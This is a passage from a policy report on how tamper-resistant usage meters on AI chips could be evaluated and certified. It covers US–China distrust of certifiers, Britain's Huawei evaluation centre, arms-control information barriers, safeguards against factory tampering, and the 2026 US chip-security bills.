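One laboratory might evaluate meters from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and each company would have to show the laboratory its source code and circuit designs. Accredited laboratories must keep such material confidential, and they can assign separate teams to competing customers.

These rules control documents better than they control what people remember. An evaluator who spends three months looking for the weakest point in one company's meter will still remember what they learned after moving to a competitor. A laboratory that holds every company's designs is also an attractive target for spies. A vendor could let evaluators read its most sensitive files only on its own premises, but it could then watch what they read and work out what they had not examined.

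If the evaluation covers only the meter and the metering path, Nvidia can keep secret most of what makes its chips fast. Nvidia would have even less to protect if the meter's design were open, although the path from the compute units would still reveal something about the accelerator.

Even with confidentiality rules, an American vendor might need a government licence before a Chinese laboratory could examine its accelerator. US export controls cover the technology for designing advanced chips as well as the chips themselves, and sharing that technology with a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States.

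### A certifier under a rival government

Recognition agreements work between governments that already trust one another. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement check one another's schemes and then accept the certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reported 36 members in August 2025, and China was not among them. Many of the certifiers have close ties to intelligence agencies or the military. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* places Canada's scheme in its signals-intelligence agency, Spain's in its national intelligence centre and the American one in the Defense Department. These agencies understand attacks well, but China is unlikely to trust their assurance that an American chip has no backdoor.

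China has some grounds to distrust American certification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006 and dropped in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened that suspicion. Between those years, a product could use it and pass NIST's algorithm tests, because the tests checked only that the product followed the standard.

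Sending the meter to a laboratory in a neutral country would not necessarily help. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments, many of which valued Swiss neutrality. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines.

China uses international standards but relies on its own certifiers. CCUF notes that countries outside the arrangement, such as China, may use the ISO version of Common Criteria. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, certain network equipment, including some servers, must pass a test or certification by an approved Chinese body before anyone can sell it. The Cryptography Law has a similar rule for encryption products that affect national security or the public interest. In December 2023 a state evaluation centre published a list of "secure and reliable"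 processors for government buyers, all from Chinese companies. The government preferred domestic parts, as it did with the TCM, China's alternative to the TPM.

Chinese companies submit products to American reviewers when they want foreign customers. In late November 2026, NIST was reviewing encryption software from Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision and a password token from Feitian. Hikvision, a camera maker, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019. NIST also listed hardware security modules from two Beijing companies, Infosec and JN TASS, as being in laboratory testing. These submissions do not commit the Chinese government to anything. A company seeking an American certificate for its own product is in a very different position from a government that must accept one for a device that could shut down its data centres.

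The dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export rules for China, shows what happens when both sides have no evaluator they accept. When China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the chip, it demanded supporting documents but published no technical evidence of its own. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, responded by comparing backdoors to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s for encryption hardware that the government could unlock. His argument was a good reason not to build backdoors, but it could not prove that the H20 had none.

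Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote domestic chips, so even a convincing evaluation might not have changed their advice.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain spent a decade trying to evaluate equipment from Huawei, a company it did not fully trust. In 2010 the two agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where specialists examined Huawei's telecoms products and source code. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its work programme. Most of what follows comes from the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

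Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. Huawei inspected the centre's new building before allowing it to hold the company's source code. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff and had evaluated 39 products in a year.

Huawei paid for the centre, but in 2018 the centre still reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. Its dependence on Huawei's money seems to have mattered less than the government's control over vetting and priorities. A regulator could use the same arrangement for the usage meter. Forty specialists at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of the value of 100,000 accelerators.

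The board grew less confident as the centre learned more. It was satisfied in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In both 2018 and 2019, it could give "only limited assurance". The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. According to IT World Canada, the board did not address many politicians' concern that the Chinese government could put pressure on Huawei.

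The most useful lesson for the meter concerns whether a product runs the source code that evaluators have read. The centre tried to rebuild Huawei's software from the source code and compare the result with what Huawei had shipped. Often it could not, because Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier work and some of its tools gave different results each time. The centre reproduced one product's software, but no British phone company could use that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board therefore could not be confident that the code its experts had read was the code running in British networks.

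Huawei responded with a $2 billion programme to improve its engineering. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that eight builds met the NCSC's requirement during 2020, and that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products that year. A meter's vendor should make its firmware reproducible from the first version, because repairing a build process later is much harder.

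The centre also depended on decisions it could not control. In 2019 the United States put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on its trade blacklist. This slowed work at the centre until Huawei moved the centre into a separate company. In July 2020, after new American restrictions, the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying some Huawei products because it doubted that it could still evaluate them well enough. The British government then ordered Huawei's removal from 5G networks by 2027. Smaller obstacles included Huawei's late delivery of six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested in 2020, and a contractual problem that limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine.

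Britain has since moved from evaluating suspect suppliers towards excluding them. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes a proposal to let ministers ban a supplier from data centres and other critical services without naming it. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the board's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021. A similar gap in reporting would be a serious failure for an evaluation of AI chips that other countries were supposed to rely on.

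A government may refuse to buy a product even after it has been given access to the source code. Microsoft gave a Chinese state evaluation centre access to the Windows source code in 2003, but China barred Windows 8 from government purchases in 2014.

### How arms inspectors handle equipment that neither side trusts

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector may have to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead before the host country dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its detailed readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. It compares the readings with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

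The host must be sure that the equipment cannot store or transmit the readings. The inspector must be sure that the equipment is genuine, because a device that always shows green would be useless. The country that supplies the equipment can satisfy itself but not the other country. Arms-control specialists call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's "authentication", so a device they describe as certified may have satisfied only the host.

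One option is for rivals to build the equipment together. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into routine use. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally show it how to make one, so the barrier had to keep weapon design information from the Norwegians.

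Random selection gives the inspector further protection. The host will not let the inspector take a device home after a measurement, because it may have recorded secrets. The host can supply ten identical devices, from which the inspector picks one at random to use and dismantles some of the others. If the inspector dismantles all nine others, a host that altered one device has a 10 per cent chance of going undetected, and a host that altered more is certain to be caught. If the inspector dismantles only one, a host that altered five has a 28 per cent chance of having an altered device used without being detected.

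With a usage meter, the data centre's owner is like the host in an arms-control inspection, and the regulator is like the inspector. A used accelerator, like a used detector, may hold secrets, so the owner might let inspectors take it apart only on the premises. But the arms-control device spends a few hours near a warhead while both sides watch, and the meter would spend years in the owner's building.

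Complexity is another obstacle. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. They reasoned that nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for future warhead inspections. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so inspectors can examine all of it under a microscope. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, according to Ansari. An old processor might be able to check licences, but it would have to sit outside the accelerator, where the owner could attack the wires between them.

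### Remedies for AI chips

Aarne and Petrie propose versions of these methods for AI chips. The costs below assume 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each.

| Remedy | Main cost | How a hidden change at the factory could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design by both sides | Long negotiations over every design choice | The factory makes something different from the agreed design |
| Open design | The vendor gives up trade secrets, and attackers can study the plans | The published plans are sound, but the chips do not match them |
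| Parallel evaluation | A second $5 million evaluation, or $50 per chip, and a rival state sees the design | The factory alters only chips that neither laboratory receives |
| Random samples for destructive inspection | $3 million in accelerators for one chip in 1,000, plus the imaging | Too few chips contain the change, or the imaging cannot show it |
| Duplicate security processors, one from each side | Perhaps another 5 per cent of the chip's price, or $1,500 | The factory alters the accelerator circuits that send the count to both |
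| Watched manufacturing | Permanent observers in some of the world's most secretive factories | Somebody makes the change before or after the steps that observers watch |

Joint design mainly protects against deliberate flaws in the plans. If each side must justify every choice to the other, a strange constant or an unnecessary circuit is harder to slip in. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure, because engineers understand physical defences less well than cryptography and cannot verify them mathematically. For firmware and the logic of the security processor, checking an existing open design may be enough. Open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already offer roots of trust, but they usually have limited funding, which governments could increase.

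In a parallel evaluation, each side's laboratory would examine the same meter, and the meter would need a certificate from both. Each laboratory could concentrate on what its government feared. An American laboratory would look for ways to make the meter undercount, while a Chinese one would look for undeclared reports or shutdown commands. If each had a 40 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time. In practice they would use similar methods and probably miss some of the same flaws.

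The biggest weakness of parallel evaluation is that a laboratory may find a flaw and not report it. A Chinese laboratory that found a way to bypass the licence check would have a reason to tell only its own government. An American laboratory might do the same with a hidden way to stop Chinese chips. A second laboratory therefore helps most with flaws that would hurt its own side. Planted flaws would discourage secrecy as well as laziness, because a laboratory could not tell whether a flaw it found had been planted as a test.

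Duplicate processors would reduce each side's need to trust the other's evaluators. In Aarne and Petrie's version, everything passes through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could falsify the count by altering its own processor. But either could stop the chip by changing its processor's output, so the design would give both sides the kill switch that China suspected Nvidia of building. It would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted, or two nested enclosures, one from each side.

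Aarne and Petrie also suggest letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want the other's enclosures to be strong. They would not let a bloc build the other's security processors, because the maker could plant a flaw in the licensing and use it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

### Changes made at the factory

Even if a chip's design is sound, the manufactured chip may not be. Evaluators can check firmware by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes, but to check a chip they have to remove its layers one at a time, photograph them and compare the pictures with the design.

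Some changes may not show up in the pictures. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how a factory could sabotage a random number generator by changing the dopants, impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, in a few of its transistors. The wiring would look normal, and the output would still pass standard statistical tests. If the meter used such a generator to create its signing key, the saboteur might be able to work out the key and forge reports. Other researchers later found that electron microscopes can reveal such changes, but only if inspectors prepare and examine the right layer.

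The number of altered chips also affects which checks will work. If the factory alters every chip, any specimen will contain the change, so imaging quality matters and random selection adds nothing. If it alters only some, sample size matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining about one finished device in 1,000. That sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and an 87 per cent chance if there were 2,048, the number DeepSeek used to train V3. If only ten chips were altered, the chance would be 1 per cent, but ten chips would be too few to hide a large training run.

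Watched manufacturing is meant to stop anyone from tampering with chips while they are being made. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping representatives of each bloc in the factory at all times, along with cameras and vetted staff. Equipment would make only the approved design unless the overseers authorised another. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the security processors, and nobody would know in advance which site would test a chip or which customer would receive it. An attacker who altered one batch would therefore struggle to get those chips past the tests and into the data centre they were targeting.

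These measures are easier to apply to a small security processor than to an accelerator. A separate processor could be made in an older factory that both sides agreed to open to observers. A meter built into the accelerator would have to be made in the same advanced factory as the rest of the chip, often one of TSMC's in Taiwan. TSMC would then have to admit observers who could learn its manufacturing secrets, and Taiwan would have to admit representatives of the Chinese government. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may also become less concentrated while governance mechanisms are still being developed, which would leave more factories to watch.

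## Deciding which public body would run the scheme

To certify the usage meter, public bodies would have to write the standard, accredit laboratories, issue certificates, make them compulsory and get other countries to recognise them. No American agency does all five today, and the agencies that know most about testing cannot make chip companies submit to it.

### Who does each job today

NIST writes the FIPS standards and, jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issues the FIPS certificates. Its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program accredits laboratories for both FIPS and Common Criteria work. For Common Criteria, the American certifier is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), part of the National Security Agency. NIAP decides which protection profiles the United States accepts and represents the country in the worldwide recognition agreement.

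These certificates are compulsory mainly for products that the government buys. Neither NIST nor NIAP could make Nvidia put a meter on chips for a private customer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security comes closer to having that power. It decides which chips need an export licence and can attach conditions to the licence, but it does not evaluate hardware.

American allies divide the work in similar ways, and the certifier usually handles recognition abroad as well.

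| | Accredits laboratories | Issues security certificates | Licenses exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST's accreditation programme | NIST (FIPS) and NIAP (Common Criteria) | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Canada | Standards Council of Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Global Affairs Canada |
| Britain | UKAS | Nobody under Common Criteria; the National Cyber Security Centre accepts other countries' certificates | Department for Business and Trade |
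| Germany | DAkkS | BSI | Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control |
| France | COFRAC | ANSSI | Economy ministry |
| European Union | National accreditation bodies | National authorities and approved private bodies, under the EUCC scheme | Member states, using a common EU list |
| Japan | National Institute of Technology and Evaluation | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |

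American certifiers have the least experience with the attack testing that the meter needs most, while Germany and France regularly certify smart-card chips at AVA_VAN.5. An American scheme would have to develop that skill or rely on German and French expertise.

### What researchers have proposed

In December 2024 CNAS recommended that NIST do the first of the five jobs, but did not ask it to certify anything. NIST would work with industry and standards bodies to "build on existing technical standards to further improve data center AI hardware security", with FIPS 140-3 as one starting point. It would collect the existing standards and fill the gaps that appeared in applying them to governance mechanisms.

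CNAS wanted the Commerce Department to create the incentive. For example, Commerce could normally approve exports to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates if a chip had secure location verification, and normally refuse them if it did not.

A step is missing between these two recommendations. CNAS expects tamper resistance to be "a crucial consideration" when officials decide whether to exempt a chip, but officials would need somebody to measure it. CNAS comes closest to this by suggesting that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency explore rewards for outsiders who find flaws, along with "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to test it. These methods can find flaws, but they would not give officials comparable results for every chip.

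The export bureau raised the idea of exemptions in October 2023, when it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, discussed technical solutions that could qualify a chip for such an exemption. Only the export bureau could grant one, regardless of which body tested the chip.

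In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues proposed audits that would use standards modelled on NIST's FIPS. A different agency could apply the same tests, so copying NIST's standard would not settle whether NIST should run the audits. Their report also favours rules "agreed by democratic nations" and warns that companies could exploit differences between national rules, and both points support an allied scheme.

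Under CSET's 2026 proposal, the export bureau would certify only the operator of the location servers, which would be an outside company to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. The usage meter would need a similar arrangement, because a regulator cannot tell that a meter has stopped reporting unless somebody knows which chips should be reporting.

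### The chip-security bills

In late 2026, Congress was considering three bills for the annual defence authorisation act. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced all three. The bills gained urgency in November after spy allegations involving Nvidia.

| Bill | What it would do | Who would check | Does it concern tamper resistance? |
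|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Commerce and Congress | No, it controls sales |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect whether exported chips have been diverted | Commerce | Only by requiring reports of tampering, in the clauses discussed below |
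| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls | Commerce and allied governments | No, it concerns factory equipment |

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the defence act. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. One advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a better chance as part of that act than alone.

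Only the Chip Security Act would require a governance mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main clauses of the version the House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

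The definition includes hardware, firmware and software, but also periodic audits at the customer's site, so Commerce could carry out the law without requiring any change to the chip. Newsroom America lists written statements from companies as another option. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The calculations for inspecting a fleet of usage meters would also fail if owners could predict the inspections.

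The bill would not require a usage meter in its first year, because the techniques required then must already be feasible when it becomes law. It might lead to such a requirement later. Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and then up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, that requirement might not arrive until December 2030, about four generations of accelerators later. Commerce could also decide not to require any. The original bill of May 2025 allowed one year for the assessment and said that Commerce "shall" impose suitable mechanisms, whereas the later version says "may".

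None of the clauses that Rehman quotes requires a laboratory to attack the mechanism before the chips are sold. Companies would instead have to tell the export bureau when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or when there was evidence of tampering. This reporting rule would catch a clumsy attacker, but not an owner who had copied a chip's key, because every reply would look correct.

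Commerce could close this gap in the detailed rules by counting a mechanism as "reliable" only if it has a certificate, and by setting a minimum strength of attack that the mechanism must withstand. Commerce could hardly demand such a certificate within a year if no profile existed, so work on the profile would have to begin before the law required it.

### What the chip industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Information Technology Industry Council, which also has Nvidia as a member, argued that the bills could make American companies less competitive and complicate export policy.

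Representative Bill Foster, who introduced the Chip Security Act with a Republican colleague, says that Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private, responding to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America. Foster also has an interest in showing that his bill is practical.

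Foster's account and the association's complaint may both be right. Nvidia already estimates locations with its monitoring tool, so tracking honest customers is feasible. But it is fair to call tracking "untested" on an owner who has opened the chip. That is a good argument for testing the mechanisms, but a weaker one for having no requirement. CSET thinks location checks are affordable and would help enforcement, but says their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies choose their own methods at first, so that they can test them before the export bureau settles on one.

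Nvidia and Huang used to argue publicly that nobody was smuggling the company's chips, but Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing them were being smuggled into China.

Three days earlier Nvidia had announced its own measures. It said it would require its monitoring tool for neoclouds outside the United States, apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to GPU servers worldwide, and set up a national security team, as Martin reports. It will also appoint a compliance chief who reports to Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The monitoring tool can track processors for US government audits, which gives officials more information than they had.

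These measures leave Nvidia to sell, operate and judge its own mechanism. A compliance chief can stop a suspicious sale, but has no independent evidence of how hard the mechanism is to fool. The export bureau could seek that evidence now by having a laboratory with physical access to a few GPUs try to make them report a false location. If Nvidia agreed, this trial would need no new law, and it would show how much work real certification would take.

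According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This is much closer to what the usage meter does than location tracking is. It would also give owners a stronger reason to attack the mechanism, so a bill of this kind should specify the testing as well as the licence.

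### Three ways to divide the work

If NIST ran the scheme, it would write the standard and issue the certificates, as it does for FIPS. If the certificate were a condition of an export licence, the export bureau would set the requirement and decide what evidence to accept. In an allied scheme, several governments would adopt one protection profile and accept one another's certificates.

| | NIST-led | Export-licence condition | Allied scheme |
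|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong in cryptography and test methods, weaker in judging physical attacks | Strong in licensing and smuggling cases, with little ability to evaluate hardware | Strongest in physical attacks, through agencies such as BSI and ANSSI |
| Capacity | Has laboratories and a review process, but would need specialists | Would have to rely on another agency or hire its own evaluators | Can share the work among several certifiers |
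| Legal force | Little over private companies | Strong for exports, none for chips that stay in the country | Depends on each government's own laws |
| Acceptance abroad | Good in Canada, less certain elsewhere | Weakest, because buyers would see it as enforcement of American policy | Good among members |

The certifier would need fewer reviewers than one might expect. Suppose ten companies each release one accelerator a year and update the meters on three older generations every three months. The certifier would have ten new designs and 120 updates to review each year. If each design took one reviewer eight weeks and each update took one week, the work would take 200 weeks, enough to occupy four or five people. NIST's FIPS reviewers handled far more than 130 certificates in mid-2026. Finding four or five people who can tell whether a laboratory has attacked a chip properly would be harder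 than paying them.

Legal force matters more, and here the United States has an advantage. NIST and the export bureau both belong to the Commerce Department, and the Chip Security Act would give its main duties to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could therefore have NIST write the tests and the export bureau require the certificate, without Congress creating a new agency. This is probably the quickest arrangement, but it would make NIST part of export enforcement, which could make foreign companies more suspicious of NIST's other standards.

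An export condition would also cover only some chips. According to CNAS, the controls cover advanced chips made abroad if they contain American components or if the manufacturer used American tools or software. They do not cover chips that an American company installs in the United States, so a regulator who wanted to measure the largest domestic training runs would need a different law. CNAS also warns that broad controls encourage foreign companies to stop using American suppliers. Requiring a demanding certificate only for American chips would add to that incentive.

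An allied scheme could cover more of the market. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and the equipment for making them. If those countries all required the same certificate, a vendor could not avoid it by moving production from one to another, though the scheme would still not cover Chinese-designed chips.

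The existing recognition agreement covers attack testing only up to AVA_VAN.3, the level included in EAL4, even for a profile that its members have written together. A meter tested at AVA_VAN.5 would therefore need a new agreement or an extension of the European one, which the United States does not belong to. Negotiations could take years. Members would also have to stop vendors from picking the most lenient certifier, perhaps by comparing how many planted mistakes each country's laboratories found.

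The export bureau could start accepting foreign certifiers' work before there is a mutual recognition agreement. It could publish a short list of approved certifiers, starting with Germany's and France's, and remove any that performed badly. This would not need a treaty, because it would be a decision about American licences. NIST could write the tests for cryptography and the accuracy of the count, while the European certifiers supervised the test attacks. If other governments later required the same certificate, the list could become the basis for a formal agreement.

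This combination is better than any of the three designs alone, provided that the export bureau does not also decide the test results. The certifier should report how much work it takes to defeat each meter, and the bureau should decide how much is enough for each destination. A meter that takes a week of laboratory work per chip to defeat might be sufficient in Canada but not in a country where smugglers are active. If one office did both jobs, a vendor with billions of dollars of chips waiting for a licence could press it to soften the test. If the jobs were separate, the bureau could still grant a risky licence, but it could not hide the risk by changing the certificate.

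Vendors may also gain less from certification than they hope. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in a mechanism before they lifted existing export controls. A certificate is more likely to stop the controls from spreading to other countries than to reopen the Chinese market. The AI Overwatch Act would close that market to the best chips for at least 18 months anyway. None of the three arrangements would by itself persuade China to accept an American-controlled meter. Beijing denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

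Export rules also change faster than chip designs. The United States tightened its 2022 controls after a year and expanded them again by the end of 2024. A designer has to settle the meter's design about two years before the accelerator goes on sale, and may not invest in it if the exemption could disappear before then. The Commerce Department could reduce that risk by promising that each chip would keep the terms that applied when its evaluation began, unless the laboratory found a serious flaw.
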